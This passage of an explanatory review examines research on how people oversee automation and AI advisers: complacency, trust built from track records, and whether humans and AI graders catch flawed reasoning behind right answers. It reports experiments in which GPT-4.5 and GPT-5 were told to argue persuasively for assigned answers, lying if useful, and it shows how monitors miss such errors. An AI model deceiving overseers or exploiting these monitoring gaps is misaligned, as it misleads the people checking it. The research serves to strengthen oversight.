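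People also check machines less when they trust them more. In the last of his four experiments, Lee found that people looked more often at the automatic controllers they didn't trust, and Muir and Moray found the same pattern in a 1996 study with a similar simulated plant. Together with the ratings, these findings make it plausible that successes raise trust and that higher trust reduces checking. As in the fact-checking study, though, how much people check could also affect how much they trust.

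Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated Muir and Moray's procedure with students and found that faith in the machine was not the best predictor of overall trust. This contradicts Muir and Moray's well-known conclusion that trust starts from faith and only later is based on the machine's dependability and predictability. The more important finding here, that people watch a machine less when they trust it, doesn't depend on the order in which trust develops.

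### Complacency, automation bias and attention

In their 2010 review of complacency and bias, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that missing a machine's failure and obeying its wrong advice both come largely from where people direct their attention. Different groups of researchers had studied the two problems for years. Someone who has come to expect a machine to work gives less attention to the gauges or raw data that could contradict it. She then misses the faults the machine misses and has nothing to check its wrong advice against.

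Their account includes a feedback loop. Each time a person doesn't check and nothing bad happens, she has a little more reason not to check the next time. A failure can break the loop, but only if she notices it. Farrell and Lewandowsky reproduced much of this pattern with a simple learning network in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), including the difference between constant and changing reliability. The network has no attitude towards the machine, so a long period in which no response is needed may be enough to produce the effect, without laziness or misplaced faith.

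Personality seems to explain little. Researchers devised a questionnaire to identify people prone to complacency, but Lee and See relate that the people it rated as more prone caught 53.4% of failures on a steady machine, while those it rated as less prone caught 18.7%.

People can also look at a display without paying attention to it. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) suspected that people were missing failures because the engine gauges were at the edge of the screen, so they moved the gauges to the centre. The twelve participants still monitored the machine poorly when its reliability was constant and well when it varied. The group was small, but the result suggests that displaying a machine's workings prominently may not make people test them.

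Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that experts are affected too and that practice alone does not prevent the problem. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) had professional air traffic controllers look for aircraft on conflicting courses. When the automation failed to flag a conflict, the controllers were less likely to spot it than when they worked without automation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which airline pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs to check. This example is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears, because a pilot might reasonably prefer shutting down a healthy engine to ignoring a real fire. The controllers' misses are harder to excuse. The two studies show that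 experts are susceptible, but not that they are as susceptible as students.

The evidence suggests that whether practice improves monitoring depends on the kind of practice. Participants in the 1993 study had four sessions with the machine and did not learn to monitor it well, and in later experiments longer training on the manual tasks did not help either. Such training makes people better at flying the simulator but gives them no experience of the automation failing. Training that exposes people to failures has worked better. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that handing the task back to the person from time to time also improved monitoring, whether they timed the change by a model or by the person's performance.

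Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to terms like "over-reliance", arguing that they can obscure several different causes and lead organisations to choose ineffective remedies, such as telling staff to be more careful. A person who misses an unflagged problem may have failed to check for it, but she may also have checked and either seen nothing unusual or let the missing alert influence a difficult judgement.

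Lyell and Coiera (2017) questioned another part of the standard account in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review of 40 studies. Human-factors researchers had mostly found automation bias among people doing several tasks at once, but some medical studies found it among people doing only one. Lyell and Coiera suggested that the bias depends on how much mental work it takes to verify the machine's output. This fits the pension fund's analyst, who has only one task but needs an hour in the accounts to check one figure. People watch four gauges well when they have nothing else to do, but auditing a balance sheet is hard even then.

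### How little checking is too little?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) raised the most serious objection to this research in *Attention and complacency*. A person with several displays can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides her attention perfectly will sometimes miss a failure. A low detection rate therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher must work out how often someone monitoring optimally would look at the machine, given how often it fails and how much harm a miss does, and then show that people look less often than that. This standard is close to the rule for deciding when a check is worth the effort, applied to each look at a display.

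In Skitka's experiments, a gauge in the simulator stayed in the red for ten seconds when something went wrong. Suppose the best schedule for a participant is to look at such a gauge for an instant every twenty seconds. If she follows it exactly, she will miss half of the unannounced faults. An experimenter who sees only her 50% detection rate might call her complacent, though she could not do better without neglecting something more important.

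The results from students who flew without an aid weaken this objection. They missed only 3% of the same events, so students could watch the gauges while steering. But they had more reason to look, because nothing else would alert them to a fault. For students with an aid that announced 94% of events, checking the gauges was less useful, so it was sensible to look somewhat less often. If they had put the attention they saved into steering, they should have steered better, yet Skitka found no significant difference in steering between the groups. This is evidence of complacency, though it could also mean that these students were already steering about as well as they could.

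Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, came closest to meeting Moray and Inagaki's standard. They calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation like that of 1993 and found that it did not depend on how reliable the automation was. They compared this model with how people had behaved. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, but they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them worse as the machine's good record grew. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that the poor monitoring was not consistent with complacency.

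In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person had to inspect to verify each diagnosis, and they recorded which ones the person opened. Participants verified too little, and those who accepted a false diagnosis had tended to check least. This method measures checking directly, which is a real improvement on inferring it from missed failures. But the researchers used full verification as the standard, and an optimal monitor of a good aid might reasonably verify less.

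Researchers have shown fairly convincingly that people watch a reliable machine less, but they have much weaker evidence that people watch it less than they should. If people look away for good reason, because their other work is more pressing, urging them to be vigilant will achieve little. An organisation that wants more checking then has to give them fewer tasks or make each check easier.

### Machines with no reasoning to inspect

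In nearly all of these experiments, the machine showed an alert, a recommendation or a pump setting without the reasoning behind it, so participants learned about it almost entirely from what Lee and See call performance. They could tell at a glance whether it was right, from gauges that the experimenters had often promised were accurate. The analyst has no such gauge, so she has a stronger reason to stop checking.

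Every failure in the simulators also produced a visible sign, such as a needle in the red zone. No participant had to notice that an automatic controller had kept the milk at the right temperature by a faulty method, so the 33% detection rate from 1993 can't be used to estimate how often people would catch flawed reasoning behind a correct answer. Such flaws may be harder to find because the result looks right, or easier because written steps stay on the screen, while a gauge returns to normal after ten seconds.

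In a separate 2004 experiment, Bagheri and Jamieson told participants how the automation's reliability depended on the situation. These participants monitored it better than people who had received no explanation. But they had learned when to be suspicious of the machine, and a chain of thought written to support a particular answer seldom includes that information.

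## Experiments on how an AI adviser's track record changes reliance

A language model can explain its answer, respond to objections and sound confident, while a gauge shows only a reading. Recent experiments test whether people still learn from a record of right and wrong answers when each answer comes with an argument. They build on simpler experiments with machine-learning models that gave predictions without reasons.

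### Stated accuracy, observed accuracy and agreement

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) had 1,994 people predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's, and could then change their own. The researchers told some of them that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large set of earlier cases, and told the rest nothing. Everyone saw the same model predictions. After 20 of the 40 cases, participants learned their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

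Before they saw the scores, people followed the model more if they had heard that it was 90% or 95% accurate. The stated figure explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to the model's answer, but only 1.4% once they knew how it had scored. So they gave a lot of weight to the model's score on 20 cases, even though the stated figure came from many more. Giving the score that much weight makes sense if the new cases differ from the old ones. But a model that is right 90% of the time will score 80% or less on 20 cases about one time in eight, so this score gave people little reason to doubt a stated 90%.

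People who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate, and then saw it score 80%, agreed with it slightly more often in their final predictions than they had before. Yin and colleagues think that participants compared the model's score with their own, since only 3.4% of them had matched or beaten it. This is a natural standard but a poor one for an overseer, because a system can outperform the overseer and still make too many errors for the job.

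Explaining an AI system's stated accuracy better may not help much. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that familiar analogies could make the figure easier to understand, but that better understanding did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately.

People who get no feedback on a model's accuracy may judge it by how often it agrees with them. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) gave 301 people the speed-dating task without telling them whether they or the model were right. The first 20 cases were ones on which most people gave the same answer and felt sure of it. The model matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group, but it was right on 14 of the 20 in every group. All participants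 then saw identical predictions on ten cases that people tend to feel unsure about. The 100% group switched to the model's answers more often than the 40% group did. They also rated the model as more accurate, reliable and understandable, although they had seen nothing about how it worked.

The majority was wrong on 6 of those first 20 cases, so a perfect model would have agreed with it on only 14. The model that agreed on all 20 had made the same 6 mistakes as the people judging it. If the analyst checked a figure against her own sense of what the company owes, she would likewise count any error she shared with the system as a success.

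Lu and Yin repeated the experiment with 466 people and revealed the model's score after the first 20 cases. Reliance then depended mostly on the score, and agreement no longer had a clear effect.

### Conversations with an adviser

The most direct evidence about language models comes from the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They used 30 questions with two possible answers, most of them about physics, probability or logic. One question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the ball's size, would be smoother. Participants answered all the questions and rated their confidence. In the first experiments, they got about half right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five questions, one at a time, with "an advisor" and gave a new answer after each conversation.

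In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For each conversation, the researchers assigned it an answer, true or false, and told it to argue for that answer as persuasively as it could, lying if that helped. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The researchers mainly measured how often participants switched to the adviser's answer.

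The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation. Over the first four conversations, acceptance of the always-right adviser's answers rose from 80% to 95%. Acceptance fell from 77% to 54% for the adviser that was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% for the one that was always wrong. The fifth conversation was about a question the student felt unsure about. For 24 of the students whose adviser had always been right, the adviser now argued for a false answer, and 96% of them accepted it.

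The students had good reason to accept that answer. They had little confidence in their own answers, and by Laplace's rule of succession, an adviser that has been right four times out of four has a 5 in 6 chance of being right again. But the result shows how little protection people have against the first error from a source that has always been right before.

The choices of the students with the always-wrong adviser are harder to defend. When a question has two possible answers and an adviser has been wrong four times out of four, its advice is a good reason to choose the other answer. Yet 61% of these students accepted its advice in the fifth conversation, whereas the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Many of them relied on a source they said they didn't trust, since the students rated this adviser's reliability at only 2.5 on a seven-point scale.

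Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who did not learn the correct answers. In the fifth conversation, they accepted the always-right adviser's answer 90% of the time, the half-right adviser's 88% and the always-wrong adviser's 89%.

Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in ways that mattered. For Experiment 3, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made the last test harder by using the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average) and having the adviser always argue for the wrong answer. Instead of having a conversation, some students saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct. The table shows how often students gave up their correct answer.

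| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, the adviser's record made a large difference. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser did slightly better than the always-right one, though this gap could easily be due to chance.

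Conversations persuaded 42% of students overall and bare hints only 17%, so students were more than twice as likely to accept a false answer when the adviser argued for it. But a good record made hints more persuasive too. With feedback, the odds that a student accepted the answer were about eight times higher for the always-right adviser than for the always-wrong one in conversations, and about five times higher with hints. The researchers could not reliably tell these two effects apart. Students may have learned that a source tends to be right without relying on the quality of its arguments.

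The arguments helped students recognise some falsehoods. Among students who had conversations with the adviser but got no feedback, it persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it in the first four conversations when its answer was true, but only 48% when it was false. There was no such gap when the adviser gave only hints. Yet students who had resisted several false arguments were as likely as the others to believe the same adviser in the fifth conversation. The researchers suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Overseers might likewise keep trusting a system if they correct its mistakes one at a time without keeping count.

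How well people resisted false answers depended mostly on what they already knew. The researchers combined the conversations from all four experiments in which the adviser's past record gave no clue to whether its current answer was true. When people were 50% confident in their own answer, the AI was about equally persuasive whether it argued for the truth or a falsehood. When they were 90% confident, the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. Overseers are therefore least able to resist false arguments on questions they are unsure about, which are also the ones where they most need help.

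### Human advisers with the same record

In Experiment 4, some of the 386 American adults recruited online had another participant as their adviser, and the others talked to GPT-5. Everyone who received advice also received feedback, and the adviser had been right in either all or half of the first four conversations.

In the fifth conversation, people accepted the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers didn't tell people whether their adviser was a human or an AI, but 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised it as one.

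People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, and so treat its past answers as a better guide to its next one. The human advisers may also have explained their answers badly. They had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, and even when that answer was true, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One supported a true answer by claiming that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall".

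A good record may have increased reliance on human advisers so little because their explanations were bad. If so, participants were judging the reasoning as well as the outcome, which would be encouraging for oversight. But the experiment can't establish this, because the AI's messages were also about four times as long as the human ones, and participants might have given it credit for length and fluency instead of soundness.

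### Is trust gained or only lost?

In the conversation experiments, people who disagreed with GPT-5 in their first conversation accepted its answer 83% of the time, before it had any record with them. The figure was 90% after four right answers, which was not a reliable increase, and 55% after two right and two wrong. The researchers had expected people to distrust the AI until it had proved itself, much as trust rose gradually while the pumps worked in Lee and Moray's simulated plant. They concluded that trust in language models seems to start high and is "lost rather than gained".

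This conclusion is probably too strong, because GPT-5's answer was true in most of the first conversations but only half of the final ones, and true answers were easier to defend. When the researchers compared conversations in which true and false answers were equally likely, acceptance rose from 74% to 90% after a good record. But they had not planned this analysis, and the increase was no longer statistically significant when they used all the first conversations and adjusted for whether the answer was true.

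Experiment 3 also suggests that successes can build trust. Its students began the last test almost certain of their own answers, so acceptance had room to rise. Feedback raised acceptance of the always-right adviser by 29 percentage points (from 38% to 67%) and lowered acceptance of the always-wrong adviser by 27 points (from 48% to 21%). Once students knew about them, successes seem to have changed acceptance about as much as errors did. The groups had only about 50 people each, and the researchers did not report a direct test of this comparison.

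People seem to trust an unfamiliar AI system a lot from the start, and confirmed successes seem to increase that trust mainly on questions where people would otherwise have kept their own answer. If so, the analyst may already have been inclined to rely on the system, and the twelve correct figures may mainly have given her no reason to stop.

It also matters whether overseers check answers before accepting them. Participants weren't allowed to look anything up, so the experiments can't show whether a good record leads people to check less. The analyst might accept nearly every figure in both her first and tenth weeks, but have stopped opening the accounts in between.

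The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The first three experiments used students at one American university, and nobody earned more for being accurate. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. Both models were instructed to persuade, whereas a system in ordinary use mostly argues for the answer it would have given anyway. Few systems in use are wrong every time, and four answers is a very short record. An overseer today is more likely to face a system that has been right hundreds of times and then makes a rare mistake. The 24 students in Experiment 1 came closest to that situation. The best-supported finding is that people need feedback to learn how reliable an adviser is, because it held when the researchers assigned feedback at random. But only the student experiments support it, since every adult who received advice in Experiment 4 also received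 feedback.

### A model of trust as a count of successes and failures

Researchers often represent someone's belief about a machine's accuracy with a Beta distribution. This is a curve over every possible accuracy from 0% to 100%, and two numbers, a and b, determine its shape. It helps to think of a as the number of successes the person has seen or imagined, and b as the number of failures. The accuracy she expects is then:

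expected accuracy = a / (a + b)

Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. Laplace's rule is the special case in which both numbers start at 1.

Suppose the analyst expects a new system to be right 80% of the time and holds this belief about as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers. Then a is 8 and b is 2. One success raises her estimate to 9/11, or 81.8%, and one failure lowers it to 8/11, or 72.7%. If a were 80 and b were 20, she would hold the same initial estimate more firmly, and one failure would lower it only to 79.2%.

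In the first case, a success and a failure each add 1 to their counts, but the failure moves the analyst's estimate four times as far, which follows from Bayes' rule when the estimate is 80%. A researcher can describe people who overreact to errors, or forgive them too easily, by giving failures a different weight from successes. In the table, the analyst starts with a = 8 and b = 2, then sees ten successes followed by one failure. Each success adds 1 to a, but the failure adds 0.5, 1 or 3 to b.

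| Weight of a failure | After ten successes | After one failure | Successes needed to return to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 88% | 5 |
| 1 | 90% | 86% | 9 |
| 3 | 90% | 78% | 27 |

With a weight of 3, one failure more than cancels the gain from ten successes. These weights are only illustrations.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared real changes in belief with the equal-weight model. Before each task, its 240 participants estimated the chance that an AI system would be right. They also said what their estimate would be after seeing it give one right answer, or one wrong one. The researchers used these replies to estimate each person's starting a and b. Participants then saw ten outcomes and revised their estimate after each.

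Their beliefs moved in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as the model predicted. If the analyst starts with 8 and 2, an estimate of 80%, and then sees the system get 6 out of 10 answers right, her new estimate under the model is 14/20, or 70%. If she adjusted only half as far, her estimate would be about 75%.

The true shortfall may be smaller than the measured one, because people find it hard to say how a future answer would change their minds, and random error in their replies would push the measured rate below 1 even if they updated perfectly. The main analysis also used fewer than half of the 7,200 trials, because it excluded people whose replies failed consistency checks. A less strict analysis that kept more trials gave a similar figure of 0.47.

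The Beta model cannot reproduce every effect of early errors, because its final estimate does not depend on the order of successes and failures. People do seem to be affected by order, but not always in the same way. Biswas and colleagues cite some research in which people gave too much weight to early evidence, and other research in which they gave too much to the latest result. Yin and colleagues warn that people could wrongly dismiss an accurate model that does badly on the first few cases they see.

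Someone could make that mistake even while following the Beta model exactly. Suppose the analyst gives failures a weight of 3 and will abandon the system if her estimate falls below 70%. If the one failure comes after ten successes, her estimate falls from 90% to 78%, and she keeps using the system. If the failure comes first, her estimate falls from 80% to 62%, so she abandons the system and never sees the ten successes that would have brought her estimate back up to 78%.

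### From one task to another

Overseers often use one AI system for several kinds of work, and they may not track its accuracy separately for each. Biswas and colleagues gave participants three tasks with what appeared to be the same AI assistant. It was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied, and participants saw the correct answer after every trial.

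People who finished one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Once the researchers controlled for this earlier estimate, the AI's actual accuracy on the first task had no detectable effect on people's starting estimate for the next.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict. A person who knows little about a system can reasonably take good work on one task as some evidence of its general quality, and real systems that do well at one task are often better than average at others. The danger is that people rely on their impression from one task instead of evidence about the next. If the analyst's experience with debt figures makes her expect more of the system when it reads a lawsuit, she will start out too confident, and if she updates at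 half speed, she will be slow to correct this.

Participants were more likely to hand a question to the AI when they thought it was accurate, and less likely when they felt confident in themselves.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from a single answer. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 kinds of task.

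For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. To study the cases where they did, the researchers trained a small language model to predict when someone's belief would change. Its average predicted probability of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Some of this difference is sensible. A right answer to an easy question about colour is weak evidence that a model can do advanced chemistry, but a wrong one is a good reason to doubt that it can.

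People generalise wrongly from a model's answers when its abilities don't follow the human pattern. Someone who can solve one puzzle about players swapping positions in a football match can usually solve another like it. Llama-2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023, solved one such puzzle but failed another with almost the same wording. People who saw its correct answer to the first became more confident that it would get the next one right.

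A more capable model can perform worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may reasonably conclude that it can do all mathematics, and then give it single-variable problems that it gets wrong. A user of the first model would soon learn to give it only arithmetic.

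The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing the models' answers with predictions of what people would expect from them. GPT-4, the most capable, matched these expectations best of the eight when a user would rely on any model that seemed more than 50% likely to be right. It matched them worst when the user required 99%, as she might if mistakes would be serious. The gap at 99% was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model, the much weaker Alpaca 7B, scored 0.392. The ranking is weak evidence about current systems, because all eight models are now old and the expectations were based on a single observed answer. The mechanism could still matter for current systems, because an overseer who has seen a system succeed at hard tasks has less reason to test it on tasks that look easy.

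## Experiments on whether people and AI graders check the reasoning when the answer is right

The analyst's thirtieth figure was right, so she could not have told from it that the steps behind it were faulty. Long before language models existed, psychologists found two reasons why people misjudge reasoning in such cases.

In 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed logically from pairs of premises. For example, if no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although that is obviously true. Participants accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable ones. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% and 56%. Psychologists call this belief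 bias. One explanation is that people examine an argument closely only when they doubt its conclusion.

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described outcome bias in 1988. In their experiments, students read about decisions that other people had made under uncertainty, such as whether to go ahead with a risky operation, and learned how each had turned out. The students knew everything the decision-maker had known, so the outcome added no information about the quality of the decision. They still rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, although students said, when asked, that outcomes should not count.

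The analyst might overlook a faulty step because the figure looks about right for a company of that size, or because she has already found the same figure in the accounts. A right answer may be all she can judge by if she can't follow the steps, but it is a poor reason not to check them when she has them and could find the flaw.

### Flawed arguments for a moral verdict

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test with AI reasoning. Each of 800 American participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers either left the reasoning intact or put one flaw in it. The flaw was an omission (a missing step that the verdict needed), a contradiction (a claim reversed so that it conflicted with the rest), or an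 invention (an added detail that was in neither the picture nor the description).

Half of the verdicts matched the labels in a benchmark of moral judgements. Participants first answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, correct verdict | Reported an error, incorrect verdict | Trust, correct verdict | Trust, incorrect verdict |
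|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invention | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

People reported every kind of flaw less often when the verdict was correct. They also trusted a system that contradicted itself but reached a correct verdict (3.10) more than one that reasoned cleanly but reached an incorrect verdict (1.97). The reasoning also affected trust, though less than the verdict did. When the verdict was correct, a contradiction lowered trust from 4.45 to 3.10.

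Trust fell mainly among people who noticed something wrong. When the reasoning was flawed, people who reported an error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who reported no error gave it 3.12, close to the average of 3.23 for reasoning without flaws.

A verdict counts as "correct" if it agrees with the benchmark's label, though people disagree about morality. The labels seem to have matched most participants' views. When the reasoning was clean, average agreement was 5.86 out of 7 with correct verdicts and 2.54 with incorrect ones. Participants were comparing the verdict with their own opinion, and nobody told them whether it was right, so the experiment is closer to a test of belief bias than of outcome bias.

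### Failing to notice or declining to object

A correct verdict could have lowered the detection rate by making people worse at noticing flaws, or by making them need stronger grounds before reporting the flaws they noticed. An organisation would need to know which, because teaching people to recognise flaws won't help much if they already recognise them but don't report them.

Signal detection theory can separate the two explanations. It assumes that any piece of reasoning gives a reader some sense that something is wrong. The strength of this feeling varies along a bell curve, and it is stronger on average when the reasoning has a flaw. The reader reports an error when the feeling exceeds her threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average feeling for flawed reasoning and the average for clean reasoning:

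sensitivity = z(share of flawed reasoning reported) − z(share of clean reasoning reported)

threshold = −z(share of clean reasoning reported)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Park and colleagues did not make this calculation, but their percentages are enough for it. For contradictions:

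correct verdict: z(55%) − z(4%) = 0.13 + 1.75 ≈ 1.9

incorrect verdict: z(82%) − z(27%) = 0.92 + 0.61 ≈ 1.5

The same formula gives the other sensitivities:

| | Correct verdict | Incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to omissions | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Sensitivity to contradictions | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Sensitivity to inventions | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Threshold for reporting an error | 1.75 | 0.61 |

By this calculation, people were at least as good at telling flawed reasoning from clean reasoning when the verdict was correct, but their threshold for objecting was much higher. With the lower threshold, they would have reported about 90% of the contradictions instead of 55%, but they would also have objected to 27% of the clean reasoning instead of 4%.

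The difference in sensitivity may be due to chance. There were about 100 people for each combination of verdict and reasoning, so the 4% who objected to clean reasoning behind a correct verdict were about four people. If eight had objected, the sensitivity to contradictions would have been 1.5, the same as for incorrect verdicts. The difference in threshold is much harder to explain by chance, because roughly four people objected in one group and 27 in the other.

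A more serious problem is that reasoning the researchers called clean may not have been sound when it led to an incorrect verdict. Two annotators had confirmed that it contained no omissions, contradictions or inventions, but it could still have rested on a poor moral judgement. Sound steps can't lead to a false verdict, so a reader who is sure that the verdict is false can infer that something is wrong with the steps, even if she can't find the fault. If only 15% of readers objected without good reason, instead of 27%, sensitivity to contradictions behind incorrect verdicts would be about 1.95, slightly higher than for correct verdicts.

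The experiment gives good evidence that a correct verdict makes people slower to object, but weaker evidence that their ability to notice flaws is unaffected. The analyst might well see that a step refers to last year's balance, feel slightly uneasy and let it pass because the figure is right.

People also reported errors less often when the reasoning sounded confident. Across all four kinds of reasoning, they reported an error 47% of the time with neutral wording and 40.5% when the researchers added phrases such as "without doubt". Average trust was 2.70 in both cases. Because these figures combine clean and flawed reasoning, confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors, less able to tell flawed reasoning from clean reasoning, or both.

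Omissions were the hardest flaws to catch, perhaps because a contradiction is visible on the page, while a reader has to realise that a step is missing. They were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six models. Some omissions are harmless, since a writer can reasonably leave out what every reader knows, and some participants may have excused the planted ones for that reason. Others are serious, for example if the steps behind the analyst's thirtieth figure didn't show which year's accounts it came from.

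### People who grade solutions for pay

People did considerably better in an experiment with school mathematics. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions and spoiled the reasoning without changing the answer. They deleted an essential step, shuffled the steps, replaced the working with a circular argument that only asserted the answer, or removed a fact from the question that the solution relied on.

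The researchers recruited 195 American adults, each of whom solved three problems and graded nine solutions to other problems. Three solutions were sound, three had flawed reasoning but a right answer, and three had flawed reasoning and a wrong answer. Participants graded each solution from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted a grade as accurate if a sound solution got a 3 or a flawed one got less than 3.

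| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solving a problem | 80.8% |
| Grading a sound solution with a right answer | 83.1% |
| Grading a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 80.3% |
| Grading a flawed solution with a right answer | 74.5% |

A right answer therefore lowered people's accuracy on flawed solutions by about 6 percentage points, far less than the 27 points by which a correct verdict lowered detection of contradictions in the moral judgements. The comparison within the table is imperfect because the solutions with wrong answers contained different mistakes, which an AI had written to look like genuine attempts. People had trouble noticing omissions here too, and were close to chance when the flaw was a missing step.

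The results suggest that an overseer could learn much more from reading the steps than from seeing a right answer. In the earlier worked example, one right answer raised the analyst's confidence in the reasoning from 80% to 86%. Sun and colleagues' participants gave full marks to 83.1% of the sound solutions and 25.5% of the flawed ones with right answers, a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. If the analyst graded steps as well as they did and found no fault, her confidence would rise from 86% to about 95%. If the only possible flaw were a missing step, it would rise to only about 91%.

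Overseers in ordinary work have much less reason to read the reasoning closely than the participants in this experiment did. Sun and colleagues told participants to grade the reasoning and showed them six graded examples. One example lost marks because its steps were out of order, even though its answer was right, and another lost marks for using facts that the question had not supplied. Participants earned $10 plus 10 cents for every problem they solved or graded correctly, and they had to pass three attention checks before starting. The problems were also easy enough for most participants to solve on their own.

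Two thirds of the solutions the participants graded were flawed, so someone who suspected every solution would usually have been right. The analyst has seen twelve correct figures in a row and has no such reason to be suspicious. The participants also had no history with whoever wrote the solutions, so the experiment can't show how a good record would have affected their grading.

Park and colleagues also asked people directly whether the reasoning contained an error, which is more prompting than most overseers get. But each participant judged only one case, with no graded examples, on a subject where people have strong opinions and can't calculate the answer. These differences could explain why people seemed so much more vigilant in the arithmetic experiment. The arithmetic results are best read as showing what ordinary adults can do when checking the reasoning is their whole job and they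 earn more for doing it well, which is probably better than overseers usually do.

### AI graders and the right answer

An organisation short of staff time might have another AI check the reasoning. Sun and colleagues gave nine models the same grading instructions and examples, with a larger set of 1,001 flawed solutions that had right answers. All nine were good at mathematics, solving at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also correctly graded at least 90.5% of sound solutions and at least 97.4% of flawed solutions with wrong answers.

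The AI graders did much worse when a flawed solution had a right answer. OpenAI's o1, the weakest, recognised only 25.2% of these solutions as flawed, and GPT-5 recognised 51.6%. The two best were Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about 79%, and Claude Fable 5, which recognised 83.4% and gave full marks to the rest, about one in six. Both scored above the human average of 74.5%, even though people had graded only the easier problems. The spread from 25% to 83% suggests that developers can reduce this weakness. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

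All nine models did poorly on solutions with a missing step, and many did poorly on shuffled ones. They were better at spotting circular arguments but still missed some. One problem asked how many trucks a collector has if he owns 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution asserted that the answer was 20, citing invented laws such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it didn't contain. The grade was generous but had some basis, since the solution did mention that 20 and its double make 60. Some of the failures may therefore reflect leniency about presentation more than an inability to follow the argument, although the instructions told the models to be strict.

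Sun and colleagues think the models tend to work out the answer themselves, see that it matches the one given, and then judge the steps leniently. They call this "answer confirmation bias" and offer three kinds of evidence.

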